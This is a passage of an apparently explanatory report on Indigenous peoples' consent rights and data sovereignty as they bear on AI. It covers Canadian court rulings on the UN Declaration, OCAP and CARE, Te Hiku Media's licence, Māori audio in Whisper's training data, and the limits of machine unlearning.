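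According to OKT Law (2025), the Federal Court held in February 2025 that Canadian courts must use the Declaration to interpret section 35 and the duty to consult, and that this required robust, deep consultation which took account of Indigenous laws (*Kebaowek First Nation v. Canadian Nuclear Laboratories*, 2025 FC 319). The judge ordered further consultation but also held that consent is not a veto (Fasken, *The Federal Court finds that FPIC is not a veto*, 2025). The holding on the veto was striking because Article 29(2) is one of the two provisions that forbid action without consent. A possible explanation is that the article requires states to "take effective measures", which a court can see as a task for legislators and not for a licensing tribunal.

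The Federal Court of Appeal unanimously reversed that decision in October 2026. Justice Webb held that the commission was right to follow existing case law on consultation because it had no power to decide how Canada should implement the Declaration. Mach reports that, in Webb's view, the federal UN Declaration Act provides "a framework for the implementation" of the articles but does not put them into effect immediately. Parliament has to resolve any inconsistency between Canadian law and the Declaration in consultation and cooperation with Indigenous peoples. A lawyer for Kebaowek pointed out that the ruling does not forbid the commission from considering the Declaration. She also asked what it means for an Act to bring the Declaration into Canadian law if doing so does not affect decisions about consultation.

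The Supreme Court may have to answer this question. Kebaowek has turned to it, according to a headline in the mid-November digest from First Peoples Law (2026), though the court would first have to agree to hear the case. For now, a federal regulator that approved AI systems would probably apply the ordinary duty to consult, and would not need an Indigenous people's consent unless Parliament required it.

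The landfill's operator lost a different case (2026 FCA 106), on species at risk, in the same appeal court. Persaud explains in *Federal Court of Appeal Ruling Dismisses the Appeal of Canadian Nuclear Laboratories* that the court sent the matter back to the minister because the reasons for the original decision were inadequate. The ruling does not revive the 2025 judgment on the Declaration.

### Gitxaala and the planned repeal

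British Columbia's Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples Act (DRIPA) dates from 2019. In the 2023 ruling on the online mineral registry, Justice Ross found a breach of the constitutional duty to consult but held that DRIPA had not brought the UN Declaration into provincial law. Having won on consultation, the Gitxaała brought a "partial appeal" (Gitxaała Nation, *BC Court of Appeal Hearing Legal Backgrounder*, 2025). This was the first time an appellate court had to decide whether DRIPA was enforceable.

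In December 2025 British Columbia's Court of Appeal ruled two to one for the nations (2025 BCCA 430). The majority held that the Declaration has immediate legal effect and that the province has a statutory duty to consult and cooperate with Indigenous peoples in fixing laws inconsistent with it. The province's mining law was one of these, according to National's *Supreme Court to hear appeal on UNDRIP’s reach in domestic law*.

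The nations won something like a right to have the law corrected with their participation, but not a right to refuse mineral claims. Justice Webb thought this similar to his own conclusion in the nuclear case, since both courts leave the correction to the government. In practice, the two differ because judges in British Columbia were willing to declare that a particular law falls short. Early in 2026, the law firm Torys (2026) could still describe the Declaration's consent standard as part of both federal and provincial law without any further steps. That description is now doubtful for federal law and may no longer be true of provincial law by the end of spring.

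Within hours of the ruling, Premier David Eby said his government would amend DRIPA. His attempts to do so "sparked outrage", according to *B.C.’s DRIPA drama, explained* (Waters, 2026). The province also appealed, and in May 2026 the Supreme Court of Canada agreed to hear the case. The participants listed on the docket (file 42200) include Kebaowek and the attorneys general of Canada, four other provinces and the Northwest Territories.

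Then the Conservatives won the provincial election. On 2 December the new attorney general, Caroline Elliott, announced that the province had asked the court to delay the hearing until after the legislature's spring 2027 session (Joveski, *B.C. seeks pause in Supreme Court case*, 2026). The government plans to repeal DRIPA in that session. Elliott argued that repeal would make "all or virtually all aspects of the appeal moot", leaving the judges little or nothing to decide (Fraser Valley News Network, *BC Attorney General Asks Supreme Court of Canada to Hold Off*, 2026). She blamed DRIPA for economic uncertainty and said that its repeal would not change the province's constitutional obligations.

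Marion Brown, a member of the Gitxaała, disputes the point about uncertainty in *Bill C-39, DRIPA, Gitxaała and the unfinished land question in BC* (2026). Brown argues that Aboriginal title did not begin with DRIPA, so repeal would leave the claims in place and remove a framework for working through them. This seems mostly right. Repeal would end lawsuits in which a First Nation challenges a provincial law as inconsistent with the Declaration, but unproven title would give investors as much reason to worry as before.

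Elliott is right that section 35 would survive the repeal of DRIPA, and with it the duty to consult about mineral claims. But the province would no longer have a statutory duty to bring its laws into line with the Declaration. Agreements made under DRIPA would also be at risk unless the repeal bill preserves them. One from July 2026 requires the Simpcw First Nation's consent to a copper mine, and the Simpcw could lose the power to withhold consent within a year of getting it.

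Repealing DRIPA would be a legislative measure that affects Indigenous peoples, so Article 19, on its face, would apply. While DRIPA is in force, First Nations can argue that ministers must consult them about repealing it. But after *Mikisew Cree*, a court is unlikely to intervene in the legislative process, and a legislature can normally repeal whatever an earlier one enacted.

A legislative majority can repeal a right to consent that rests on an ordinary statute. A treaty protected by section 35 is much more secure, though it can take decades to negotiate. If a new government repealed a clause requiring First Nations' consent to the use of their data, a company could train an AI model on that data before the next election.

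If the Supreme Court grants the delay, the 2025 ruling will remain the law in British Columbia until the repeal. The judges can decide an appeal even when it is moot if they think the question is important enough. If they don't, Kebaowek's case may be their next opportunity to explain what this kind of Act does.

### What UN bodies ask of AI

UN bodies have approached consent and AI mostly through data. The fullest treatment is *Right of Indigenous Peoples to data* (2025), a draft study by the UN Expert Mechanism on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples for its July 2025 session. The study describes respect for free, prior and informed consent in data governance as a legal obligation, not just good practice.

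The legal basis for a right to data is indirect. EMRIP finds the right "implied" in 13 of the Declaration's articles. Article 31, which covers traditional knowledge, supports it well because that knowledge often exists as recordings and documents. Article 42, under which UN agencies and states should promote the Declaration, supports it much less. EMRIP also acknowledges that many states have yet to put consent into national law.

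The claim is also very broad. "Indigenous data" in the study includes any information that "may affect" Indigenous peoples. Flow measurements from the Smoky River and many satellite images would qualify. No state could obtain consent for every use of such data, and EMRIP accepts that the same rules cannot apply to every kind. A people's legal claim is probably strong for a sacred story, reasonable for its health records and weak for river flow measurements.

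Some of the study's examples show why consent to data collection would not be enough. When India digitised its land records, the new system did not provide for collective ownership, and Indigenous Adivasi communities lost land. Asking them for permission to copy the old records would not have prevented this, because the harm came from how officials designed the new ones. Even a formal consent process may not secure trust. EMRIP credits Colombia with one in its 2018 census, but elsewhere in the study it reports that census-taking there left Indigenous peoples mistrustful about how others would use their data.

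In its formal advice, annexed to the study, EMRIP recommends that states and companies ensure adherence to free, prior and informed consent in AI, and that they give effect to Indigenous data governance when they use data in generative AI systems. The advice is not binding by itself, although a legislature can adopt it and a court can cite it.

The same is true of the Permanent Forum on Indigenous Issues, which advises the UN's Economic and Social Council. EMRIP cites the Forum's support for official statistics that count Indigenous peoples separately. That aim can conflict with Indigenous control over data, since somebody has to collect the information first. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN meeting in July 2026, let Indigenous speakers address governments directly, but it makes no binding rules.

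### Consent after each model update

An article in the *UN Chronicle*, the UN's magazine, calls for consent throughout an AI system's "design, deployment, evaluation and revision" (United Nations, 2026). The article does not represent an official UN position. It also calls for Indigenous people to sit on the bodies that set standards and audit systems, and argues that some knowledge should not be digital at all. Article 19 of the Declaration gives some support for continuing consent, because it covers "adopting and implementing" a measure. A ministry that retrains its benefits model is still implementing it, so a people's agreement at the launch may not cover later changes.

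Consent is hardest to obtain when a model is revised. Suppose 40 peoples contribute recordings to a speech-recognition model, and the developer updates it every month. Asking each people about each update would require 480 decisions a year, most of them about trivial fixes. EMRIP reports "research fatigue" among Inuit in Greenland, where constant studies have brought many people no noticeable benefit. Monthly requests for consent would probably add to that fatigue. If representatives approve every update without reading about it, their consent is not informed.

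Asking for consent only once is too little. A people that agreed to a tool for transcribing its elders' speech did not agree to one that imitates their voices, and an update could add that ability without any new recordings.

A workable agreement would specify which changes need a new decision from the people. These might include adding recordings, using the model for another purpose, selling it, or letting outsiders download it. Routine fixes would need only notice. The agreement would also have to cover unintended changes. For example, a developer might replace the underlying model to improve its accuracy, and later find that the new version recites a story which only some members of the people may hear. The developer would therefore have to run tests before each release, written with the help of the people's own speakers, and return to the people if the model failed. The tests would need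 to be written carefully, because a test for a secret story can reveal part of it.

Withdrawing consent is even harder. The developer can close a service and, at some expense, train a new model without the recordings, but it cannot recall copies of the model that others have downloaded. For the people concerned, publishing the model may be closer to the relocation in Article 10 than to a revocable permit, and they would have good reason to insist on a separate, explicit decision about publication.

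## OCAP and CARE and what gives them force

An agreement about updates to an AI model depends on who decides for the people concerned and who holds their recordings. First Nations in Canada began working out rules on both points in the 1990s, when they set up their own health survey, and those rules became OCAP. OCAP and the later CARE principles bind a company or a ministry only through other rules, and their effect also depends largely on whose computers hold the data.

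### OCAP and the health survey

In 1994 Canada's federal government launched three large national surveys that left out First Nations people living on reserves. A committee of the Assembly of First Nations responded by ordering a separate First Nations health survey, with a pilot in 1997. *Ownership, Control, Access and Possession (OCAP™)* (2014), by the First Nations Information Governance Centre (FNIGC), traces the OCAP principles to a 1998 brainstorming session of the survey's steering committee. FNIGC is a non-profit organisation that grew out of that committee. The principles were first called OCA, for ownership, control and access, partly in reference to the Oka Crisis of 1990, an armed standoff over Mohawk land in Quebec. The steering committee soon added possession.

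Ownership means that a community collectively owns information about itself, much as a person owns their personal information. If 300 members of a First Nation answer questions about diabetes, each has a claim over their own answers, and the nation has a claim over what the answers reveal about it as a whole. Control extends from choosing the questions to destroying the files. The designers of the first survey chose to ask about residential schools and suicide, alongside questions that matched those in other Canadian surveys.

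Access means that a First Nation can see data about itself, wherever it is held, and decide who else may see it. Under the survey's code of ethics, a national body approves requests for national figures and regional organisations approve requests for regional ones, but only the First Nation concerned can release figures about a single community. A speaker from a health authority that looks after data for 33 First Nations said that delays in getting its own data affect a community's ability to plan and protect health, according to Windspeaker's *Data access delayed or denied has serious implications for First Nations*. Possession means physical control of the data. First Nations organisations hold the survey's data, and the government gets only a limited licence to use it.

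OCAP is for First Nations, not for Inuit or Métis, and each nation may interpret it differently. FNIGC's *The First Nations Principles of OCAP®* recounts that FNIGC trademarked the name after finding that researchers and others were distorting the principles. The trademark protects the name but not any data, so a company that ignores all four principles does not infringe it if the company never uses the word "OCAP".

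### CARE and open data

Scientists published the FAIR principles in 2016 because too much research data became useless once a project ended. FAIR data is findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. For a health survey, this means a description that people and software can search, clear terms for getting the files, a standard format that works with other data, and enough detail about the method for others to use the results.

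FAIR does not cover who the data describes or who gains from its reuse. Roberts and Montoya (2023), in *In Consideration of Indigenous Data Sovereignty*, object that FAIR leaves out power differences and the history of how others acquired the data. An international network of Indigenous data specialists drafted CARE to fill this gap, and the Global Indigenous Data Alliance issued it in 2019.

Collective benefit, the first of the CARE principles, means that an Indigenous people must gain from the data. A diabetes survey should help the people plan a clinic, not just supply a researcher with articles. Authority to control means that the people decides through its own institutions who may use the data, so it can refuse a drug company access. Responsibility requires those who use the data to show how their work helps the people. They should also build its skills, perhaps by training members to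 analyse the next survey. Ethics puts the people's rights and wellbeing first at every stage, including later uses. IBVL, a British Columbia library of Indigenous genetic variants, describes ethics partly as correcting imbalances of power. In the diabetes survey, ethics might mean asking a village before publishing figures that would single it out.

CARE covers what the data is for, which OCAP mostly leaves to each nation. But CARE has no principle of possession, so an organisation could adopt it in good faith while keeping all the data on its own servers.

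OCAP and CARE conflict with open science less than they appear to. Brown, West and colleagues (2026) point out in *Data Findability, Governance, and Community Engagement for Māori Research Data Sovereignty* that FAIR requires clear conditions of access but doesn't require data to be open. A nation could list its diabetes survey in a public catalogue and still restrict access to the answers. Listing it may even help with governance, because people can't govern data they can't find. Brown and colleagues say New Zealand's universities "have no idea what data they have" about Māori. They want universities to identify this data, recognise the authority of the right tribe, subtribe or other Māori body over it, and maintain the relationship with that body throughout the data's life.

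Publishing raw data so that others can check the results, as a journal or funder may want, conflicts with a nation's control over that data. Anyone can copy published data, and UBC Indigenous Initiatives' *AI Reflections* (2025) warns that bots gathering material for generative AI are likely to scrape anything open access. A nation could instead let independent researchers check the analysis on its own computers. That would keep much of the scientific value, though checking would be slower and fewer people would do it.

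### When everyone consents and the group is harmed

Privacy law usually protects an identifiable individual, who can agree to or refuse the use of their personal information. Once someone removes the names and other identifying details, most of the protection ends. Ordinary privacy rules do not recognise a community's interest in information. Some provincial statutes do, so FNIGC goes a little too far in claiming that no Western law does.

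In the 1970s researchers studied alcoholism in Barrow, a mostly Iñupiat town in Alaska, and announced their unfavourable findings at a press conference in Philadelphia. People in Barrow and nearby communities stigmatised the town's residents, and the town's bond rating fell. Consent from every participant would not have prevented this. No names were leaked, but the findings were about the town as a whole, so they also harmed residents who had not taken part in the study.

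An AI model could do similar damage less visibly. Suppose a lender trains a credit model on survey records that have no names but show which village each came from. The model may then give lower scores to everyone in a particular village, including children who apply for their first loan ten years later.

Under OCAP, the community would have had a say before the Barrow findings came out. It might have asked the researchers to leave out the town's name, or to discuss the results locally first. The worry is that it might also have suppressed the findings.

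### Who is bound, and what happens on breach

The routes by which data principles become binding vary a great deal in strength:

| Route | Who is bound | Who enforces it | What happens on breach |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TCPS 2, Canada's research ethics policy | Institutions eligible for federal research grants, and their researchers | Ethics boards, universities and the funding agencies | A board can stop the study; the agencies can withhold or recover money and bar researchers from applying |
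| Other funding conditions | Whoever accepts the money | The funder | The recipient may lose the funding or have to repay it |
| Data-sharing agreement | The parties that signed | The parties, in court if necessary | Termination, deletion of data or damages, depending on the terms |
| A First Nation's own law | The nation's offices and people under its jurisdiction | The nation | Refusal of permission or a penalty; uncertain against outsiders |
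| Provincial access-to-information statute | Provincial ministries and other public bodies | An information commissioner or ombudsman, then the courts | A possible order about the record, but nobody can take back a released copy |
| Local Contexts labels | Nobody, by the label alone | Nobody, except through public pressure | Loss of trust |
| IEEE 2890 | Organisations that adopt it or promise to follow it | Usually a customer or partner | Whatever the contract provides |

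### Research ethics and who speaks for a people

The three federal agencies that fund most university research in Canada make compliance with their ethics policy, TCPS 2, a condition of funding. Chapter 9 of the Panel on Research Ethics' *TCPS 2 (2022)* requires researchers to seek to engage an Indigenous community when a study is likely to affect its welfare, for example because the study recruits people by Indigenous identity. A diabetes study on a reserve would normally need approval from both the university's ethics board and a body that the First Nation designates.

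Under the policy, researchers should respect a community's own research code but also make sure that OCAP is consistent with their institution's rules. FNIGC calls this self-regulation by government and academics. Universities can give Indigenous reviewers a larger role. Carleton University in Ottawa now has an Indigenous research ethics board and a new policy from April 2026, according to a Carleton Research Ethics Board newsletter (2026).

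TCPS 2 has two large gaps for AI. It does not bind companies that take no money from the agencies. It also requires neither ethics review nor community engagement for research on publicly available information, although it recommends that researchers seek culturally informed advice.

FNIGC holds that a First Nation's own government speaks for the nation. An Indigenous professor on the research team cannot consent for a nation, because the professor does not answer to its leaders. This rule works well for diabetes figures from one reserve but is harder to apply to a ceremonial song, since custom may give authority over the song to certain elders rather than the elected council. Approval from both is preferable under TCPS 2. If they disagree, the researcher must inform the ethics board, but the policy does not specify whose view prevails.

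Most people in Canada who identify as Indigenous live outside First Nations, Inuit or Métis communities. Under TCPS 2, an urban organisation such as a friendship centre or health centre can count as their community. This is practical, but people who use a clinic have not necessarily chosen it to represent them. A Toronto hospital might have records on members of a hundred nations. Consulting each nation about every study could take years, but consulting only one Toronto organisation would leave them all out.

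Individual members can always refuse to take part, because their leaders' approval does not replace their own consent. The harder case is a member who wants to speak when the leaders object. TCPS 2 allows researchers to critically examine Indigenous governments without engaging their leaders in the usual way. Its examples of critical research include Sisters in Spirit, in which the Native Women's Association of Canada interviewed the families of missing and murdered women. Some exception like this seems necessary, because a council with full control over data could otherwise block a study of its own conduct.

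FNIGC rejects the charge that First Nations' control biases research, partly by calling it Eurocentric, which does not answer it. A 2006 review by a Harvard University project is better evidence against the charge. It found that the health survey's 2002–03 round was technically rigorous and had many advantages over comparable surveys elsewhere. But a well-run survey does not show whether a council would publish findings as unwelcome as those from Barrow.

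### Contracts, laws and labels

In the early 1990s the Havasupai Tribe in Arizona approved a diabetes study, and researchers later used the data without consent for work on schizophrenia, inbreeding and migration. Members of the tribe had to sue, and in 2010 the university's governing board settled for $700,000. A detailed advance agreement can limit later uses of data and provide a simpler remedy than a lawsuit.

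The Tui'kn Partnership, five Mi'kmaq First Nations in Nova Scotia, has an agreement with the province that links a register of the nations' members to provincial health records. This lets the nations measure how well their health services work. The linked data stays separate from the rest of the province's records, and a committee decides on each request to use it. Any of the five nations can leave and have its data removed, but not from an AI model already trained on it.

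An agreement in Ontario between the Chiefs of Ontario and ICES, a health research institute, counts any dataset that can identify a First Nation as First Nations data, even one made by filtering provincial records by postal code. ICES also has to protect information that identifies a community as strictly as information that identifies a patient. This closes the gap that ordinary privacy law leaves, though only for data at ICES.

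First Nations have also passed their own privacy laws and set up research review committees. These work best against someone who needs the nation's cooperation, such as a researcher who wants to visit its reserve. FNIGC's *A First Nations Guide to the Access to Information Act* (2024) holds that First Nations' laws govern their data anywhere in Canada. A court probably would not enforce those laws against a Toronto company that had copied a public database, unless a treaty or statute extended them that far. But if the company had promised in a contract to follow the nation's law, breaking that law would also be a breach of contract.

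Provincial statutes usually help by letting officials keep a First Nation's information confidential. Ontario's statute lets them refuse a request for information that an Aboriginal community gave in confidence, or whose release could harm the province's relations with that community. Because officials can choose whether to refuse, this protects the community less than a right to insist on secrecy would.

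Local Contexts, a non-profit, offers digital labels that communities can attach to recordings and datasets. One label marks material for use only at a certain time of year. Careful archivists will respect it, but it does not stop a web crawler from copying the material. Labels may still have some legal value, because a company that copied a labelled file would find it harder to claim it did not know the community's terms.

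IEEE 2890 is an engineering association's recommended practice for recording where Indigenous peoples' data came from and which people it relates to. If a government required its AI suppliers to follow the standard, a supplier without these records could lose the contract. With good records, a developer would also know whom to ask for permission, which can be nearly impossible to work out after a song has passed through several datasets.

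### Why possession matters

In 2001 Health Canada, the federal health department, began giving the consulting firm Brogan detailed records of prescription drugs that First Nations people had received through a federal benefits programme. The department removed information that identified individuals but left in community codes, and Brogan offered the data for sale to drug companies. First Nations learned of this only in 2007, after the department had agreed to a five-year extension. Health Canada argued that no privacy interest remained. It also believed that the Access to Information Act would have required it to release the records if Brogan had requested them.

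That Act lets any citizen or permanent resident request records that a federal institution controls, normally for $5. It protects information that an "aboriginal government" supplies in confidence, but its definition of that term has only ten entries, mostly for nations with treaties or self-government agreements, and leaves out most of Canada's 600 or so First Nations. Officials can't keep a promise of confidentiality to one of the excluded nations unless another exemption applies, because the statute overrides any agreement. For some kinds of confidential information, officials must try to notify the nation before release, but the nation can only object and cannot block the release. FNIGC adds that officials who release records in good faith are immune from lawsuits, no matter how much harm the release causes.

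An AI developer could therefore request federal data about First Nations' health or schooling, with names removed, and train a model on it. FNIGC protects itself by giving the federal government only information it would accept being made public. Most First Nations cannot be so selective, because they must report data in return for funding for programmes and services.

Simply closing federal records would also hurt First Nations, who use the Act to get information about themselves. The Tui'kn Partnership had to file a request under the Act for a copy of the federal register of its own members.

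The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *2025 review of the Access to Information Act* proposes protecting confidential information received from any body authorised to act for a people with section 35 rights, and adding an exemption for Indigenous knowledge. These changes would fix the narrow definition, but they probably would not have stopped the Brogan deal, because the drug records came from pharmacists and not from First Nations. In October 2026 the federal information commissioner said she expected to see something in December or January, but did not know whether it would change the Act or only how departments administer it (Legree, 2026, *Liberals set to update access-to-information law*).

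The surest protection is for a First Nation, or an organisation it trusts outside government, to hold the data. That takes secure servers and trained staff, which a nation of 500 people can rarely afford alone. FNIGC and its partners plan a network of regional centres to serve every First Nation. Federal money for the first phase ran out on 31 March 2025, according to *Implementation of the First Nations Data Governance Strategy* (2025), an AFN resolution calling for more funding. FNIGC gets most of its revenue from federal contracts, according to its 2024–25 annual report, *Coming Together*, so it depends on federal money to move data out of federal control.

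Training is further along. By July 2026, more than 10,000 people, including federal and provincial employees, had completed FNIGC's online course on OCAP, according to FNIGC's *2026 Archives* (2026). But even if a federal department's whole staff had taken the course, the department would still have to answer access requests.

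## Indigenous data in the training of AI models

A people that keeps its data on its own servers can decide who trains an AI model on it, but its options shrink once somebody else has a copy. Suppose a tribal radio station has an archive of interviews in which elders describe their childhoods, in a language that few young people speak. Developers of speech-recognition models want exactly this kind of audio, ideally with written transcripts. The tribe loses control in stages as the archive becomes part of a model:

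| Step | What the tribe can still do | What it has lost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recording | Refuse, set conditions, keep the only copy | Nothing yet |
| Collection by a developer | Refuse a developer that asks; try to block or sue one that scrapes | After scraping, the chance to decide beforehand |
| Assembly into a dataset | Demand deletion from whoever hosts the dataset | Knowledge of who has copies |
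| Training | Ask the developer to retrain without the archive | Any simple way to withdraw the archive's influence |
| Release of the weights, the numbers that make up the model | Ask websites to stop hosting the model | Control over copies that others have downloaded |
| Outputs | Publicise errors; ask for a filter | The power to decide how the model uses the language |
| Inferences about people who supplied nothing | Help a member contest a particular decision | Protection through a member's own refusal to be recorded |

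### Te Hiku Media and its licence

Te Hiku Media started in 1990 and belongs collectively to five Māori tribes in the far north of New Zealand. Its archive holds about 1,000 hours of recordings of native speakers, some of them born in the late 19th century, according to NVIDIA's *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language*. Te Hiku kept the archive off the big global platforms because their terms require uploaders to sign over certain rights. It built its own platform, which about 20 Māori radio stations now use.

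To make the archive searchable, Te Hiku needed software that could transcribe Māori. Duncan, Leoni and colleagues recount in *Fit for our purpose, not yours* that a community campaign gathered nearly 400 hours of labelled speech for the first model. Te Hiku's own language experts later transcribed recordings from the archive, and a senior expert reviewed each transcript.

Under Te Hiku Media's *Kaitiakitanga License*, named after the Māori word for guardianship, Te Hiku is the guardian of the data people share with it and of the models and tools it makes from that data. Te Hiku rejects plain open access because Indigenous peoples often lack the resources to benefit from public goods, so outsiders would gain most from free tools and data. Te Hiku calls the licence a work in progress.

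Others have begun to use the licence. A New Zealand government lab has made it the default for Māori cultural content, according to Digital.govt.nz's *Sharing cultural content made with the Lab*. The lab embeds the licence in each image, report or video so that the conditions stay with the file when someone copies it. Like a Local Contexts label, an embedded licence does not stop a scraper from collecting the file.

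### Whisper and the 1,381 hours

In September 2022 OpenAI released Whisper, a speech-recognition model trained on 680,000 hours of audio from the web. Mahelona, Leoni and colleagues (2023) objected in *OpenAI's Whisper is another case study in Colonisation*, on behalf of Papa Reo, Te Hiku's language technology project. In a passage that Willison (2023) quotes, they asked where OpenAI got its Indigenous data and who gave it "the right to create a derived work".

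Chandran (2023), in *Indigenous groups in NZ, US fear colonisation as AI learns languages*, reported that Whisper's training data included 1,381 hours of Māori. The figure comes from OpenAI's own paper, *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (2022), which lists those hours as translation data, meaning audio in another language paired with English text. OpenAI used software to identify the language of each recording, and most of the more than 8,000 hours of translation data that the software labelled as Welsh turned out to be English speech with English captions. The Māori total may contain the same mistake, so the true amount could be well below 1,381 hours.

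Nobody outside OpenAI can check the count, because the company published the model but not the recordings. The paper thanks "the millions of people who were involved in creating the data" but doesn't identify them. An overcount wouldn't weaken Te Hiku's objection much, because a company that doesn't know whose speech it has can't have asked those speakers for permission.

It is also unclear whether any of the audio came from Te Hiku. The station controls its own archive, but other broadcasters, universities and families have put Māori speech online too. Controlling an archive therefore protects the recordings in it but does much less to protect the language.

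### The Algonquian dictionaries

The Algonquian Dictionaries Project publishes online dictionaries and other resources for a family of Indigenous languages that includes Cree and Innu. Azin, Caudill and colleagues (2026), in *IKTRACE*, report that the project forbids unauthorised data mining, and that in one case it demanded that improperly extracted data be deleted from AI repositories.

The project could make this demand because the data was still recognisable and somebody was hosting it. Deleting a dataset from a repository stops new downloads there, but it doesn't remove copies people have already downloaded or change models already trained on those copies. Indigenous peoples therefore need to find copied datasets early, which is difficult if the files no longer show where they came from.

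Taking the dictionaries offline would be safer, but learners need them to look up words. *Seeking Indigenous Data Sovereignty in the Age of Data Scraping* (2026), a paper about another online language archive, warns that extraction for language models affects every digital archive. Requiring a login for bulk downloads is a reasonable compromise, because learners can still look up words without logging in and the archive at least has a record of anyone who requests 20,000 words.

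### The claim about 1,800 datasets

Inter Press Service's *International Day of the World's Indigenous Peoples 2025* (2025) states that researchers in 2023 identified "over 1,800 AI training datasets containing Indigenous cultural content", most of them without evidence of free, prior and informed consent, but it does not name the study.

The figure of 1,800 probably comes from a 2023 audit by the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers who trace where AI training data originated. DailyAI's *Digital colonialism in the age of AI and machine learning* describes the initiative's work as a study of 1,800 popular datasets. The researchers examined roughly that many text datasets, mainly for their licences, creators and sources, and did not set out to count how many contained Indigenous material. They also found that popular hosting sites gave no licence for more than 70 percent of the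 datasets, which someone may have turned into the statement about missing consent.

The year and the number both match, so a misreading is the most likely explanation, though there is no direct proof. Nobody seems to know the real number, and counting would be hard because a dataset's label rarely identifies the people whose stories or speech it contains. Whisper is a better example of developers using Indigenous data without consent, because its developer reported the hours of audio itself.

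### Why a trained model cannot simply forget

The largest Whisper model has about 1.55 billion weights. Training adjusts them slightly after each batch of audio clips to reduce the error in the model's transcripts. If *w* stands for all the weights, one step is:

*w*(new) = *w*(old) − *s* × *g*

Here *g* is the direction in which the error on this batch rises fastest, and *s* is a small step size. OpenAI repeated this up to about a million times.

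Suppose an elder's interview is in batch 1,000. It changes the weights slightly, and every later update depends on those changed weights. Subtracting the elder's original update at the end would therefore not produce the same model as training without her interview. The model also doesn't keep separate weights for Māori, since a weight that helps it recognise a Māori vowel may also help it recognise a Spanish one.

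The surest remedy is to retrain the model without her interview, but this can be very expensive, and only someone with the rest of the training data can do it. Bourtoule and colleagues proposed a cheaper method in 2019, which has to be set up before training. The developer splits the data into parts, trains a separate model on each part, and combines the models' answers. A developer who put the tribe's whole archive in one part could later retrain only the model for that part. But each model learns from less data, which usually makes the system less accurate, so few developers of large models are likely to choose this method voluntarily.

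Most research on "unlearning" seeks to remove material from a model without retraining it from scratch. A typical method trains the finished model a little more so that it gets worse on the unwanted material while keeping its performance on everything else. Ideally, the model would then behave as if it had never been trained on that material. However, it is hard to tell whether the information is gone or the model has only stopped producing it. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues tested language models that had undergone unlearning and found that they retained 21 percent of the unwanted knowledge on average. The figure rose to 83 percent after the researchers stored each model's weights less precisely, a routine way to save memory. Other researchers have recovered supposedly removed material by briefly training a model on a small amount of related text.

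By 2025, researchers could often suppress a source in a large model but could rarely prove that they had removed its influence. A developer that offers unlearning to an Indigenous people in 2026 should have to show that the result holds after compression and further training. If it can't, the people should treat the offer as a filter that may leave their data's influence in the model.

Unlearning is also poorly suited to speech models. Most experiments try to remove particular facts or passages, whereas Te Hiku's complaint concerns a model's general ability to process Māori. Deleting one elder's interview would barely affect that ability. Removing the ability altogether would mean discarding every Māori speaker's recordings, including those of speakers who are glad the model works in their language.

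In *Māori language governance & removal*, a discussion on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, someone posting as mmitchell proposed working with Māori on how others may use their data, then retraining OpenAI's Whisper without the Māori language and releasing it again. Sanchit Gandhi replied that only OpenAI could retrain the model because only it had the dataset. He suggested that users could instead stop Whisper from ever choosing Māori as the language of a transcript. That setting affects only the copies where someone turns it on, and it leaves the model's weights unchanged. Keoni Mahelona of Te Hiku answered that his organisation wanted to know what the data was and how OpenAI had obtained it, and did not want access to it.

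### What the model produces

OpenAI let anyone download Whisper's weights, so it can't recall them. Te Hiku offers its own tools through an online service. Users send audio to Te Hiku's computers and never receive the model, and Te Hiku can refuse customers or cut them off. But the service stops working if Te Hiku's computers or the user's internet connection fails.

Errors in a model's output can also harm a language. Karim's *Bridging the Digital Divide* reports that Danielle Boyer, an Ojibwe robotics inventor, says ChatGPT can generate fake words in her language and that non-Indigenous authors are using AI to write inaccurate children's books about Indigenous languages and cultures. A child who learns a fake word from such a book may have no fluent grandparent to correct it. If the book's text reaches the web, a developer may scrape it and train the next model on the mistake. Withholding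 good recordings does not prevent this and may make it worse.

A model can also affect people whose data was not used to train it. A credit model trained on a village's survey records would affect villagers who did not take part in the survey, and a model trained on recorded speech could have a similar effect. If a woman refuses to be recorded, a bank's model trained on her cousins' voices could still recognise her accent and treat her as a higher credit risk. Privacy law might let her challenge the bank's guess about her, but it would not normally give her any right over her cousins' recordings.

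### Copyright, contract and the WIPO treaty

Copyright protects a particular recording or text, but not a language's words, sounds or grammar. A developer that copies an interview for training may infringe copyright, but the resulting model's ability to reproduce Māori pronunciation is not in itself an infringement. The copyright may belong to the university or broadcaster that made the recording, and an old story may have no copyright owner.

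Exceptions weaken the protection further. European Union law lets commercial developers copy works they can lawfully access for data mining, unless the rightsholder has reserved that use. If a university owns the recordings, the university decides whether to reserve that use, even if the elders' descendants object. In New Zealand, the Waitangi Tribunal, which investigates Māori claims against the Crown, recommended changes to intellectual property law in its Wai 262 report. According to guidelines from the University of Waikato (2024), reform is still needed to address those recommendations and recognize guardianship in law.

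Contracts are more flexible, because a people can set its own conditions on training, deletion and publication. A media release on RNZ, New Zealand's public broadcaster, describes a project involving Te Hiku in which nobody may rebroadcast or reuse recordings except as agreed, and which provides for a review of how well the tools handle dialects. But a contract normally binds only those who accept it, and those who scrape data usually haven't accepted one. Contracts can also work against a people, as Te Hiku recognised when it read the global platforms' terms.

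The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a UN agency, adopted a patent treaty on genetic resources and associated traditional knowledge in May 2024. Suppose a company uses AI to search old interviews with elders for plant remedies, then applies to patent a drug based on one of those plants and on what the elders knew about it. In a country that has joined the treaty, the company would have to disclose where the plant came from and which people provided the knowledge.

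The 2024 WIPO treaty on genetic resources and associated traditional knowledge requires patent applicants to disclose which Indigenous people provided the knowledge an invention is based on, but not to get that people's consent or pay them. Failure to disclose doesn't normally invalidate a patent on its own, unless the applicant intended fraud. An applicant who doesn't know the source may declare that instead. A chemist who gets the idea from a language model could truthfully say she doesn't know whose knowledge it was, so training on unlabelled text could make the duty to disclose much less useful. The older Nagoya Protocol covers consent and fair sharing of benefits, but also only for genetic resources and the knowledge associated with them. Neither treaty covers an elder's childhood memories or a song about a river, or regulates their use in training a model.

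### The cost of leaving a language out

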